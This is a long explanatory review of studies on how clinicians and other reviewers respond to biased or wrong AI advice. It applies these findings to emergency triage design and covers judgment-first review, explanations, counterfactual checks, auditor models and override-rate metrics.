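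In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with the same rare disease. An AI had labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

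The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled high-sensitivity and 56% of those labeled low-sensitivity. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

The physicians' own choices could make a false label look true. With treatment rates like these, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 with the other label. The difference comes entirely from withholding the drug. A physician who noticed only that one group did worse would take this as support for the AI. To find the error, they would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

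Even that comparison would have been weak, because an average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, which leaves a margin of error of about 28 percentage points on the difference in recovery rates. A physician who believed the AI at the start could reasonably still have believed it somewhat after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible for people who knew nothing else about the disease, but still find it worrying that the physicians' ratings didn't reflect the evidence more closely.

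The error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2. The correct rating was zero in both cases. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could have seen that most of them recovered anyway. With 70% recovering untreated, no drug could have raised the recovery rate by more than 30 points.

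The physicians may have answered a simpler question than the one they were asked by considering only the treated patients. In both experiments, their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If so, they overlooked the untreated patients, whose outcomes were the only evidence that the drug was useless.

It also isn't clear that the AI caused the effect. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels from a human expert, or a group that saw no labels. In an earlier study by the same team, ordinary internet users had made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers did not present as coming from an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, those who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, didn't follow the labels significantly more. People may trust labels whoever supplies them,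 in which case choosing reviewers who are skeptical of AI wouldn't solve the problem.

The labels had nothing to do with race, sex or language, but the same mechanism could easily keep a biased triage system in use. If the AI rates one group's patients as less urgent, they wait longer and get fewer tests. Staff then find fewer serious illnesses among them, at least in the short run, and the low ratings seem justified. A nurse who checks the records carefully may end up trusting the software more. Her department might get better evidence by fully examining a random sample of patients with low ratings, since the AI's advice would then not determine which illnesses staff find.

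The experiment greatly simplified medicine. A physician can take a patient's history, examine them and consult colleagues, which could reveal an error that recovery rates alone would not. A triage nurse has less of this information than most physicians, but more than the participants had.

### When the reviewer shares the AI's bias

People find it especially hard to notice wrong advice that matches their own mistakes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 laypeople to decide from a list of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People tend to give too little weight to how common each disease is (base-rate neglect), so they may suspect a rare disease too often. The AI advice came from one of two models, one of which had the same fault because its training data contained too many dengue cases.

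The two biases reinforced each other, and the faulty model made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the AI. The model trained on balanced data helped them rely on it more appropriately. The sample was small, and this was again a systematic error about diseases, not about groups of people, but the study illustrates a difficulty in auditing human review. Von Felten and colleagues point out that when a reviewer's first opinion matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell from the decision whether the reviewer relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently. A high rate of agreement could come from good advice, uncritical reviewers, or a bias shared by the reviewers and the AI.

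Reviewers may also miss biased advice because they share the bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, distinguish automation bias from "selective adherence", in which decision-makers follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. A nurse who believes that some patients exaggerate their pain might accept a level 4 (less urgent) rating for them but question the same rating for others. In signal-detection terms, her threshold for questioning the advice differs between groups.

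Reviewers who correct errors unevenly can create a disparity even when the AI has none. Suppose the AI undertriages 10% of urgent patients in both groups, and the nurse corrects 30% of these errors in group A and 60% in group B. The final undertriage rates are 7% in group A and 4% in group B. In-Mind notes that human oversight can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair, and cites Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), a study of fairness when people use algorithmic risk assessments.

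Selective adherence doesn't seem to occur everywhere. In the hiring experiment, when the AI recommended only one group's candidates for a high-status job, participants followed its advice equally closely whichever group it favored. Although this is less troubling than selective adherence, it is no better at keeping biased advice out of decisions.

### Professionals who oversee discriminatory advice

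The most direct evidence on whether professionals resist a discriminatory AI comes from outside medicine. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

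The reviewers may have rejected a good deal of advice, but they didn't reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice. One would expect this pattern from people who weren't sensitive to the discrimination. A reviewer who ignores a third of all advice, fair or not, and judges those cases without bias would look independent if we counted overrides, but would still pass on about two-thirds of the AI's bias.

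Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions. A person can see that advice is discriminatory and follow it anyway, either because they agree with it or because they think their employer would. Training such a person to recognize bias wouldn't help, because they already recognize it. The European Commission similarly distinguishes "hard" interventions, which restrict badly intentioned uses of AI, from "soft" ones, which help people who mean well. The research team followed the experiment with interviews and workshops, partly because choices alone can't show whether someone missed the discrimination or accepted it.

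Clinicians in the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues also followed biased recommendations about as closely as unbiased ones. This makes it harder to dismiss the Joint Research Centre's result as peculiar to lending and hiring, although a nurse's professional duty to a patient may be stronger than a recruiter's duty to an applicant.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by contrast, concludes that human oversight is important for reducing bias in hiring. It compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. However, recruiters who search by hand are not reviewing an AI's advice.

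The study used real decisions, an advantage over simulations. But the jobs and recruiters may have differed across the three ways of working, so the human contribution is harder to isolate than in an experiment. The study also measured only gender.

The recruiters' task may explain part of their success. A recruiter can look over the whole list before sending it, notice that it contains nine men and one woman, and take another hour over it, but a triage nurse decides about each patient separately, usually within minutes. If seeing many cases together helped the recruiters, a hospital could show nurses their last hundred decisions broken down by patient group. About ten of those patients would be urgent, however, so nurses would notice only a very large gap between groups.

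## Designing the advice and the review

A nurse can learn from reviewing her last hundred decisions, but those patients have already been triaged. The patient at the desk is affected by how the department has set up the review, including when the advice appears, what comes with it, and who may overrule it. The department faces these choices whether the software makes recommendations or only raises flags.

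### Judgment first or advice first

Decision software often shows its rating first and asks the user to confirm or change it. A department could instead have the nurse record her own rating before she sees the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders, using criminal cases instead of patients.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

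In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But after the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group at that step, and this difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Once the wrong ratings were on the screen, 31% of the people who had judged first got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

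Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen the option in between, a medium probability of guilt. Similarly, a triage nurse might think a patient is level 2, see that the AI recommends level 4, and settle on level 3. A count of accepted recommendations would classify her decision as independent, even though the patient would still go to the waiting room.

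Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's advice therefore seems to improve that judgment but not to stop the advice from changing it. The department benefits only if it uses the first judgment, for example by letting it stand until a second person agrees to lower the urgency. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a person decides, the AI offers a second opinion, and a third party settles disagreements. They didn't test it, and their participants were laypeople judging crimes.

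People who judge a case before seeing advice can still use good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, the chest-pain trial, doctors also answered first. The advice then raised their accuracy from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Because the two gains were about equal, the gap in accuracy barely changed.

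Recording the nurse's opinion before showing her the advice adds a modest amount of time, because she has to form an opinion anyway. If recording it takes 30 seconds per patient, it adds half an hour to a shift with 60 patients. On a crowded night, though, she might enter level 3 for everyone to see the advice sooner, which would make the first judgment worthless.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer see that advice rests on bad grounds. Laxar and colleagues tested whether it changes how far physicians follow the advice. Each physician saw computed survival estimates with an explanation for about half of the patients and without one for the rest. The measure was

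weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

A physician who starts at 60%, sees a computed estimate of 30% and ends at 45% has moved half of the way to the estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Months later, the physicians who still remembered the two systems rated their trust in the explained one at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the unexplained one. The explanations seem to have increased physicians' trust in the system more than they changed how physicians used its advice.

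The explanation was a graphic of influential factors with randomly generated values, so nobody could have used it to tell good advice from bad. The experiment can't show whether a truthful explanation would help people do so.

It did find the same tendency to compromise. Physicians ignored the advice in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway towards it. When admission to intensive care depends on the estimate, moving halfway can greatly change a patient's chance of getting a bed. In the study's model, that chance was 5% at an estimated survival of about 30%, 50% at 51% and 95% at 71%. On that curve, a physician who lowers the survival estimate from 60% to 45% cuts the patient's chance of a bed from about 80% to about 30%.

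Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations of biased AI advice. The clinicians came from hospitals in 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). McKnight's Senior Living reports that they read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. A standard model improved accuracy by 4.4% in the study's main result, while systematically biased models reduced it.

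The explanations marked what the model had relied on in the patient's image. For the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighting did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy.

One possible reason is that, even with an explanation, clinicians must do most of the reasoning themselves. A clinician who sees the highlighted bone still has to realize that it is irrelevant to pneumonia, infer that the model is responding to age, discard its prediction, and diagnose the patient without it. Bias may be even harder to detect in advice from a language model. If a model underestimates the urgency of chest pain in women, its explanation will probably mention the patient's normal pulse and mild pain, which are true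 and sound sensible, and leave out her sex.

Even with ordinary AI, explanations may add little. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check. If a department wants explanations, it should probably choose short ones that a nurse can check against the patient, such as "no breathlessness", rather than a ranking of statistical factors.

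Longer explanations also take more time. The physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study spent about three minutes on the first patient and two and a half on the last. Laxar and colleagues discuss a design in which the physician and the software each justify their reasoning, but warn that it would take longer than ordinary advice.

### Showing the reviewer a comparison patient

A nurse can't compare the child in front of her with an otherwise identical child from another group, but software can. Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiasing on the Fly*, propose running a small counterfactual audit on every case as it arrives:

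1. The software copies the record and changes only protected details, such as sex or race, until it has a copy for every combination.
2. It runs the copies through the same model.
3. If every copy gets the same result as the original, the result stands.
4. If any copy gets a different result, a reviewer sees the original, the copies and an explanation of how the model treated each.
5. The reviewer accepts or overrules the result, and the system records the decision.

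Mamman and colleagues argue that fairness tests during development don't protect a system once it is in use. Their proposal is still an unvalidated concept designed for tabular records, whereas much of a triage record is free text.

False alarms could be a serious problem. With two sexes, five racial groups and two languages, each patient has 19 copies. Suppose the model is unbiased but unstable, so that each copy has an independent 3% chance of getting a different rating. Then at least one copy will differ for 1 − 0.97¹⁹, or about 44%, of patients. A nurse who gets a bias alert for almost every second patient will soon stop reading them. Running each copy several times would reduce the false alarms but take more computing, and comparing fewer groups would reduce them but leave some groups unchecked.

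The display can also miss bias. If a woman's note calls her "anxious" and that word lowers her rating, every copy contains the word too, so comparing them won't reveal its effect. Nor can the nurse tell from a difference between copies which rating is correct. For chest pain, a patient's sex can be medically relevant. If the software flags a man's case because the copy describing him as a woman got a less urgent rating, a nurse could make the ratings equal by lowering his, without helping any patient.

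Reviewers might at least understand such a display. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives a high rating to an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and greater trust is useful only when the advice is trustworthy.

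### Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong

Software could withhold bad advice instead of helping the nurse recognize it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained one model to predict which emergency patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and a second, the auditor, to predict when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the auditor flags a prediction, the clinician doesn't see it and decides without advice.

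They tested this on records from two American hospitals, Vanderbilt and Beth Israel Deaconess, with simulated clinicians. Each began with the triage level that real staff had assigned. If the AI predicted something worse, the clinician always accepted the prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For everyone else, the clinician accepted it 20% of the time. A second test used the decision to discharge a patient and a prediction of whether the patient would return within 30 days.

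The table shows results for a realistic model. Each number is the chance that the method ranks a patient who had the bad outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Decision and hospital | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees all advice | Auditor hides doubtful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
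| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding the AI's doubtful advice prevented most or all of the harm in discharge decisions, where the clinicians were better than the AI. In triage, the AI was better, and hiding advice removed much of its benefit. So before installing an auditor, a department would need to know whether the AI is better than its own clinicians at the task.

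Brown and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups defined by race, age and gender. With the realistic model, decisions were often fairer when the auditor hid doubtful advice than when clinicians saw all the advice. But when clinicians were more accurate than the AI, hiding advice made decisions no fairer than their unaided decisions. This makes sense, because clinicians triage a patient unaided when the auditor hides the advice, so any disparity in their own decisions remains.

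These results provide little evidence about biased undertriage. The simulated clinicians never moved anyone to a less urgent level on the AI's advice, so the simulation leaves out the most direct way such advice does harm. Brown and colleagues also didn't test a systematically biased model. If an auditor learned that advice is often wrong for one group, it might withhold all advice for that group, including good advice.

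An auditor that checks the advice before the nurse sees it takes none of her time, but she will notice when the screen is blank. She may read the blank screen as reassurance, or she may trust the advice she does see more because it has passed a check. Tests with simulated clinicians can't show which of these reactions real nurses would have.

### Warnings, training and required reasons

Warnings are easy to add, but they don't work reliably. In the tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the mislabeled samples. The error rate was 20% for those who had read that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, so the evidence that one wording works better than the other is weak.

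In one experiment, a general warning cut these errors from about 30% to 17%. In the next, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning helped mainly after the AI was switched off.

A nurse can't tell from a general warning which advice to distrust. If an audit finds that the software rates women with chest pain as less urgent than they are, a notice about this could appear whenever such a patient arrives. The nurse could read it in a few seconds, and it would direct her attention to the right cases. But she might also start raising the urgency rating of every woman with chest pain automatically, and the notice would mislead her if it stayed up after an update fixed the problem.

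Training takes longer and has mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which language models helped more when physicians also had training in AI literacy or a structured way of working with the model. But the paper's own randomized study, in which physicians received spoken suggestions from a language model during a consultation, found signs of overreliance. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians despite their training. These findings are compatible if training helps people use good advice but does not make them much better at spotting bad advice. They concern accuracy, so they don't show whether training narrows a gap between groups.

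Requiring written reasons is supported more by argument than by trials, and much depends on who has to give them. Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and an official who changes its estimate needs another person's approval. According to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time. The approval rule may not be the main cause, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Triage software that requires a reason only for overrides would also make agreeing easier.

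A better rule would require nurses to give a reason for every low-urgency rating, whether or not they agree with the AI, and to mention something about the patient in that reason. In the chest-pain trial, some doctors who had rated the patient too low said they were reassured because the symptoms had gone away. Once someone writes that down, a colleague can point out that heart symptoms often come and go. Nurses may start pasting in a standard phrase, though, especially if nobody reads the reasons.

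### Who reviews, and with what authority

Experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better, but not well enough to solve the problem. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported by Sánchez, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, also found much less automation bias at the higher of two levels of training (odds ratio 0.09). It included only about 20 residents, however, so the true effect could be far smaller.

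Seniority made less difference when the advice was hard to check. Laxar and colleagues found no significant difference in weight on advice between residents and fully qualified physicians when the advice was a survival estimate that nobody could verify. This suggests assigning experienced nurses to complaints, such as chest pain, where experience helps them notice what the AI's advice misses, rather than putting the most senior person in charge of reviewing the advice.

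Departments shouldn't count on the AI to free the time that review needs. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in the diagnostic-reasoning trial described earlier took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that was not significant. If a shift has 60 patients, recording a first judgment takes 30 seconds per patient, and a second nurse spends four minutes on each of the six patients (10%) for whom the first nurse and the AI disagree, the review takes 54 minutes of nursing time. If managers don't add that time, nurses will skip part of the review.

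A department could also let a nurse raise a patient's urgency on her own but require a colleague's agreement before she sets it below her own first judgment. This guards against undertriage but causes more overtriage, so it suits a department with spare capacity better than one that is out of beds.

### One patient, two reviews

Suppose a 58-year-old woman felt breathless and tired this morning, with pressure across her chest and upper back that faded after she sat down. Her pulse, breathing and oxygen level are normal, and she rates the remaining discomfort at 2 out of 10. The AI advises level 4, but she should be level 2 because a possible heart attack is a high-risk situation under question B of the Emergency Severity Index.

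In a weak version of the review, the nurse opens the record and finds "Level 4" already filled in, above a line giving the software's accuracy as 90%. The explanation lists normal vital signs and mild pain. She can accept the rating with one click, but to override it she must give a reason and call the charge nurse. Eleven people are waiting. She feels uneasy about the chest pressure and changes the rating to level 3, which seems like a sensible compromise. The woman sits in the waiting room for two hours, and the hospital records the case as one in which a human corrected the AI.

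In a strong version, the screen first asks the nurse whether the situation is high-risk and what level she would give. She enters level 2 because of the woman's chest pressure and breathlessness. The AI's level 4 appears only after she has answered. Because it is less urgent than hers, her rating stays in force, and the woman gets an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, while a second nurse reviews the case. The second nurse sees both ratings and the reasons for each, without knowing which came from the AI. She can also ask for a counterfactual comparison, which causes fewer false alarms here because the software runs it only after a disagreement. She confirms level 2, and the whole process takes perhaps five minutes of nursing time.

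If nurses behaved like the participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 66 out of 100 would record the right level before seeing the AI's, and only 43 would give it afterward. Keeping the first judgment in force could then protect 23 patients, at least until the second nurse saw them. These numbers come from a very different task, so they only illustrate how such a rule could help.

The strong version still doesn't help the 34 patients whom the first nurse rates wrongly, at least when her mistake matches the AI's, because without a disagreement there is no second look. This could easily happen with chest pain. The patient in the chest-pain trial had similar symptoms, and before seeing any advice, most of the doctors rated the case too low and none rated it too high.

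A fixed rule can cover some of these patients. For example, nobody over a certain age with chest pressure or unexplained breathlessness could be triaged below level 2 until an experienced clinician had read an ECG. Such a rule works even if the nurse and the AI share a bias against women, because it doesn't depend on either of them suspecting a heart problem. It would keep many healthy people at level 2 for a while, and it can still fail, since some of the doctors in the trial had the ECG and seem to have missed its subtle changes.

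### Correcting the model

All these measures rely on nurses to correct biased advice for each patient, but the developer could reduce the bias for all patients at once. In the earlier example, biased advice added 20 percentage points to the gap between two groups, and review reduced that to 10. If the developer cuts the added gap to 4 points, at most 4 remain, even if nurses correct none of it. The developer's fix also works just as well at night and doesn't make anyone wait.

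The right correction depends on where the model's bias comes from. Besides training the model on patients' outcomes, a developer can remove stigmatizing phrases from the notes given to it. Software that generates counterfactual copies of a patient could also give the patient the most urgent rating that any copy receives. This would spare the nurse the alerts, but with an unstable model and 19 copies, it would overtriage many patients. Each of these changes needs a new audit, because a correction that helps one group can hurt another.

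Even so, a hospital may still need human review. Developers can only correct biases that someone has measured, and an audit of race and sex may miss a bias against people who arrive by ambulance from a nursing home. Brown and colleagues point out that a model can also get worse as patients and clinical practice change. An auditor that nobody updates can get worse too. Some important information is also never written in the note. For example, the woman with chest pressure may turn grey and start to sweat while she waits.

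## Checking the review in live use

If a nurse accepts an AI's advice to put a woman at level 4, then notices her turning grey and moves her to level 2, the hospital's record may show only "level 2". To find out whether its review works, a hospital has to record the AI's advice, the nurse's first decision and the reason for any change for every patient, and then compare groups of patients.

### What to record

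The log needs six things for each patient:

- the reviewer's first judgment, if the department asks for one before showing the advice
- the advice as it appeared on the screen, with the version of the software that produced it
- the final decision, with the time of arrival and the time at which care began
- the reason for any override
- the outcome, meaning what the patient turned out to need
- the patient's group

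If nurses don't record a first judgment before seeing the AI's advice, the log will look the same whether a nurse thought level 4 was right or thought level 2 was right and gave way to the AI. Collecting nurses' judgments on a large scale seems feasible. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers at seven New York hospitals compared a model's predictions of who would need admission with assessments by more than 500 emergency nurses, covering nearly 50,000 visits in two months.

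The time care began matters because staff don't always see patients in order of their triage levels. The Yale Daily News article *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* reports a study of the queue at Yale New Haven Hospital, where these patients got lower priority. If a nurse corrects a child's level from 4 to 3 but the child still waits longer than other level 3 children, the correction will look like a success in a log that records only levels. Arrival time matters too, because Sax and colleagues found more mistriage in the evening, at night and at weekends. A group that tends to come at night could therefore seem to suffer from biased advice when the cause is the night shift.

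Reasons for overrides are most useful when many are read together. A developer can learn little from one note that a mother "couldn't describe the pain without an interpreter", but forty such notes in a month would show where to look for a problem. The reasons can also identify overrides unrelated to the patient, such as a downgrade because the department was full.

The patient's group should cover more than race and sex. *AI Triage in Primary Care*, a viewpoint article, warns that error rates may also vary with age, language and access to digital services unless someone deliberately tests for and monitors this. A hospital should add any detail that its audit of the model has linked to worse advice, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies.

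### Outcomes that mislead

The outcome is the hardest item to get right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses the "selective labels problem", in which an outcome is visible only if an expert takes a certain action. A test result, for example, exists only if a doctor orders the test. Suppose the AI and the nurse both rate a man with a heart attack as level 5, and he goes home without an ECG. If another hospital treats him the next day, the log may record the decision as correct.

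Treatment can also cause the opposite error by making a correct override look unnecessary. If a nurse raises a patient's triage level and early antibiotics prevent septic shock, the patient never needs intensive care, and her override looks like overtriage. A nurse who catches more of these cases will therefore seem to make more unnecessary overrides.

A hospital can partly solve both problems by having experienced nurses re-rate a random sample of cases. They should see only the information the first nurse had, without the AI's advice, the final level or the outcome. Where possible, they shouldn't know the patient's group either. But De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, so the hospital should look at outcomes as well. If the experienced nurses find no gap between two groups, but far more patients in one group return within three days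 and need admission, they may be missing something.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

Many hospitals could already calculate how often nurses override the AI's advice. Suppose two departments each get 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong, and nurses in each department override 100 pieces. Both departments can report 90% agreement.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden (of 100) | 70 | 10 |
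| Sound advice overridden (of 900) | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong final decisions | 60 | 180 |

The last row assumes that overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision and overriding sound advice always produces a wrong one. If the nurses had accepted all the advice, each department would have made 100 wrong decisions. Review lowers that number by 40 in the first department and raises it by 80 in the second, where nurses override sound and wrong advice equally often, as they would if they chose at random. The useful comparison is between the override rates for wrong and sound advice, which are 70% and about 3% in the first department and 10% for both in the second.

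A falling override rate is ambiguous too, since it could mean better software or less checking.

If the nurse records a triage level before seeing the AI's advice, the department can measure how often she keeps her level when she was right and the advice was wrong, and how often she changes it when she was wrong and the advice was right. In a good review, both rates are high. The department shouldAlso compare them across patient groups. If nurses keep their correct level against wrong advice for 80% of patients in one group and 60% in another, there is a disparity that an overall override rate would not show.

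### The same review for two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 urgent patients, and the AI undertriages 150 in group A and 50 in group B. The table shows how many remain undertriaged under two patterns of review.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice alone | 150 | 50 | 10 points | 3 |
| Nurses catch 40% of errors in both groups | 90 | 30 | 6 points | 3 |
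| Nurses catch 40% in A and 60% in B | 90 | 20 | 7 points | 4.5 |

When nurses catch 40% of the errors in both groups, the gap falls from 10 points to 6, but an urgent patient in group A is still three times as likely to be undertriaged as one in group B. Whether a hospital appears to have made progress therefore depends on which of the two figures it reports. The gap is closer to what patients experience, since it measures how many more patients per hundred are harmed in one group than in the other. The unchanged ratio shows that the nurses are correcting a share of all the AI's errors rather than its bias specifically.

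When nurses catch more of the errors in group B, they make 90 corrections instead of 80, and the total number of undertriaged patients falls from 120 to 110. Group A gains nothing compared with the first pattern, and its patients are now 4.5 times as likely as group B's to be undertriaged. A manager who watched only the totals would still prefer this department.

Counting overrides by group can also mislead. With equal catch rates, nurses correct 60 errors in group A and 20 in group B only because the AI makes more errors in group A. The difference could look like special care for group A, or even favoritism. To bring group A down to the 30 undertriaged patients left in group B, nurses would have to catch 80% of the AI's errors in group A.

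Nurses can also add errors. Suppose that, besides catching 40% of the AI's errors in each group, they wrongly lower the urgency of 20 patients in group A and 10 in group B whom the AI had rated correctly. That leaves 110 patients undertriaged in group A and 40 in group B. These added errors widen the gap from 6 points to 7 but lower the ratio from 3 to 2.75. A hospital that chooses its measure after seeing the results could describe the same change as better or worse, so it should always report both.

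Whether a 6-point gap is acceptable also depends on the gap the nurses would have without the AI. If they would have none, 60% of the advice's 10-point gap remains after review. If they would have a 3-point gap, the share of the added bias that remains is (6 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 43%. If they would have an 8-point gap, the reviewed decisions are fairer than the nurses' decisions would be without the AI. A department can estimate this baseline in live use by withholding the advice for a random sample of patients, which is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the advice helps.

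Small departments will need to pool their data, because catch rates are calculated only from the cases the AI got wrong, and a small department has few of those. With 150 errors in one group and 50 in the other, a 20-point difference in catch rates has a margin of error of about 16 points.

### What live triage studies have measured

Published studies of AI triage in live use contain little of this. One of the larger ones covers three emergency departments in a single American health system. The departments introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the study includes 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and after each introduction. Taylor and colleagues reported it in *NEJM AI*, and Levin, Steinhart and colleagues later used its data for an economic analysis in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026).

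The software estimates a patient's risk of three outcomes: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. Its inputs are age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. It converts the risks into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5, with a plain-language explanation, and the nurse can choose a different level.

After the software was introduced, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. So the nurses probably followed the advice often enough to change how the departments worked, but the number of visits also rose by 9.6%, so the mix of patients may have changed too.

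At the old rate, about 21,800 of the later patients would have been at levels 4 and 5, but 32,300 were. If the extra 10,500 all had minor problems, they benefited from a faster route through the department and freed beds for others. If some were seriously ill, it matters who they were and whether nurses had a chance to notice. The software does not use race or language as inputs, but a short list of medical problems might mean that a patient is healthy or that they rarely see a doctor.

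Members of the same team published a separate letter on fairness, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). Three of its seven authors list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the software's maker. A webinar announcement in Becker's Hospital Review, *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), claims that the software made detection of severe illness more accurate, especially for marginalized groups. AI CERTs, a training company, puts the gain in sensitivity at 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. These figures are secondhand, so they need some caution.

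Even if the results are accurate, they measure the software and the nurses together. The same improvement could come from nurses who accepted nearly all the advice of a fair system or from nurses who corrected the advice of a biased one. Black patients would benefit either way, but only the second case would be evidence that the review works.

Nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted software that recommends one of four triage levels, which nurses can accept, question or override. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 of the 196 eligible nurses. Those who felt freer to question the advice or report concerns without blame had a more favorable attitude to the software. The survey measured attitudes and intentions, not triage decisions, so it doesn't show how many errors the nurses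 caught. It does suggest that a similar survey would be a useful addition to the log, because a low override rate is much less reassuring if nurses are afraid to override. For the same reason, a hospital that uses the log to discipline individual nurses will probably make it less reliable.

Reviews of the wider literature find the same gap in the evidence. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the pooled chance that software ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't was about 87%. But Ashour and colleagues acknowledge that the findings on fairness were projected from assumptions, not observed. A hospital needs to find out how nurses will respond to advice about each group, and any projection of fairness under human review has to assume that response.

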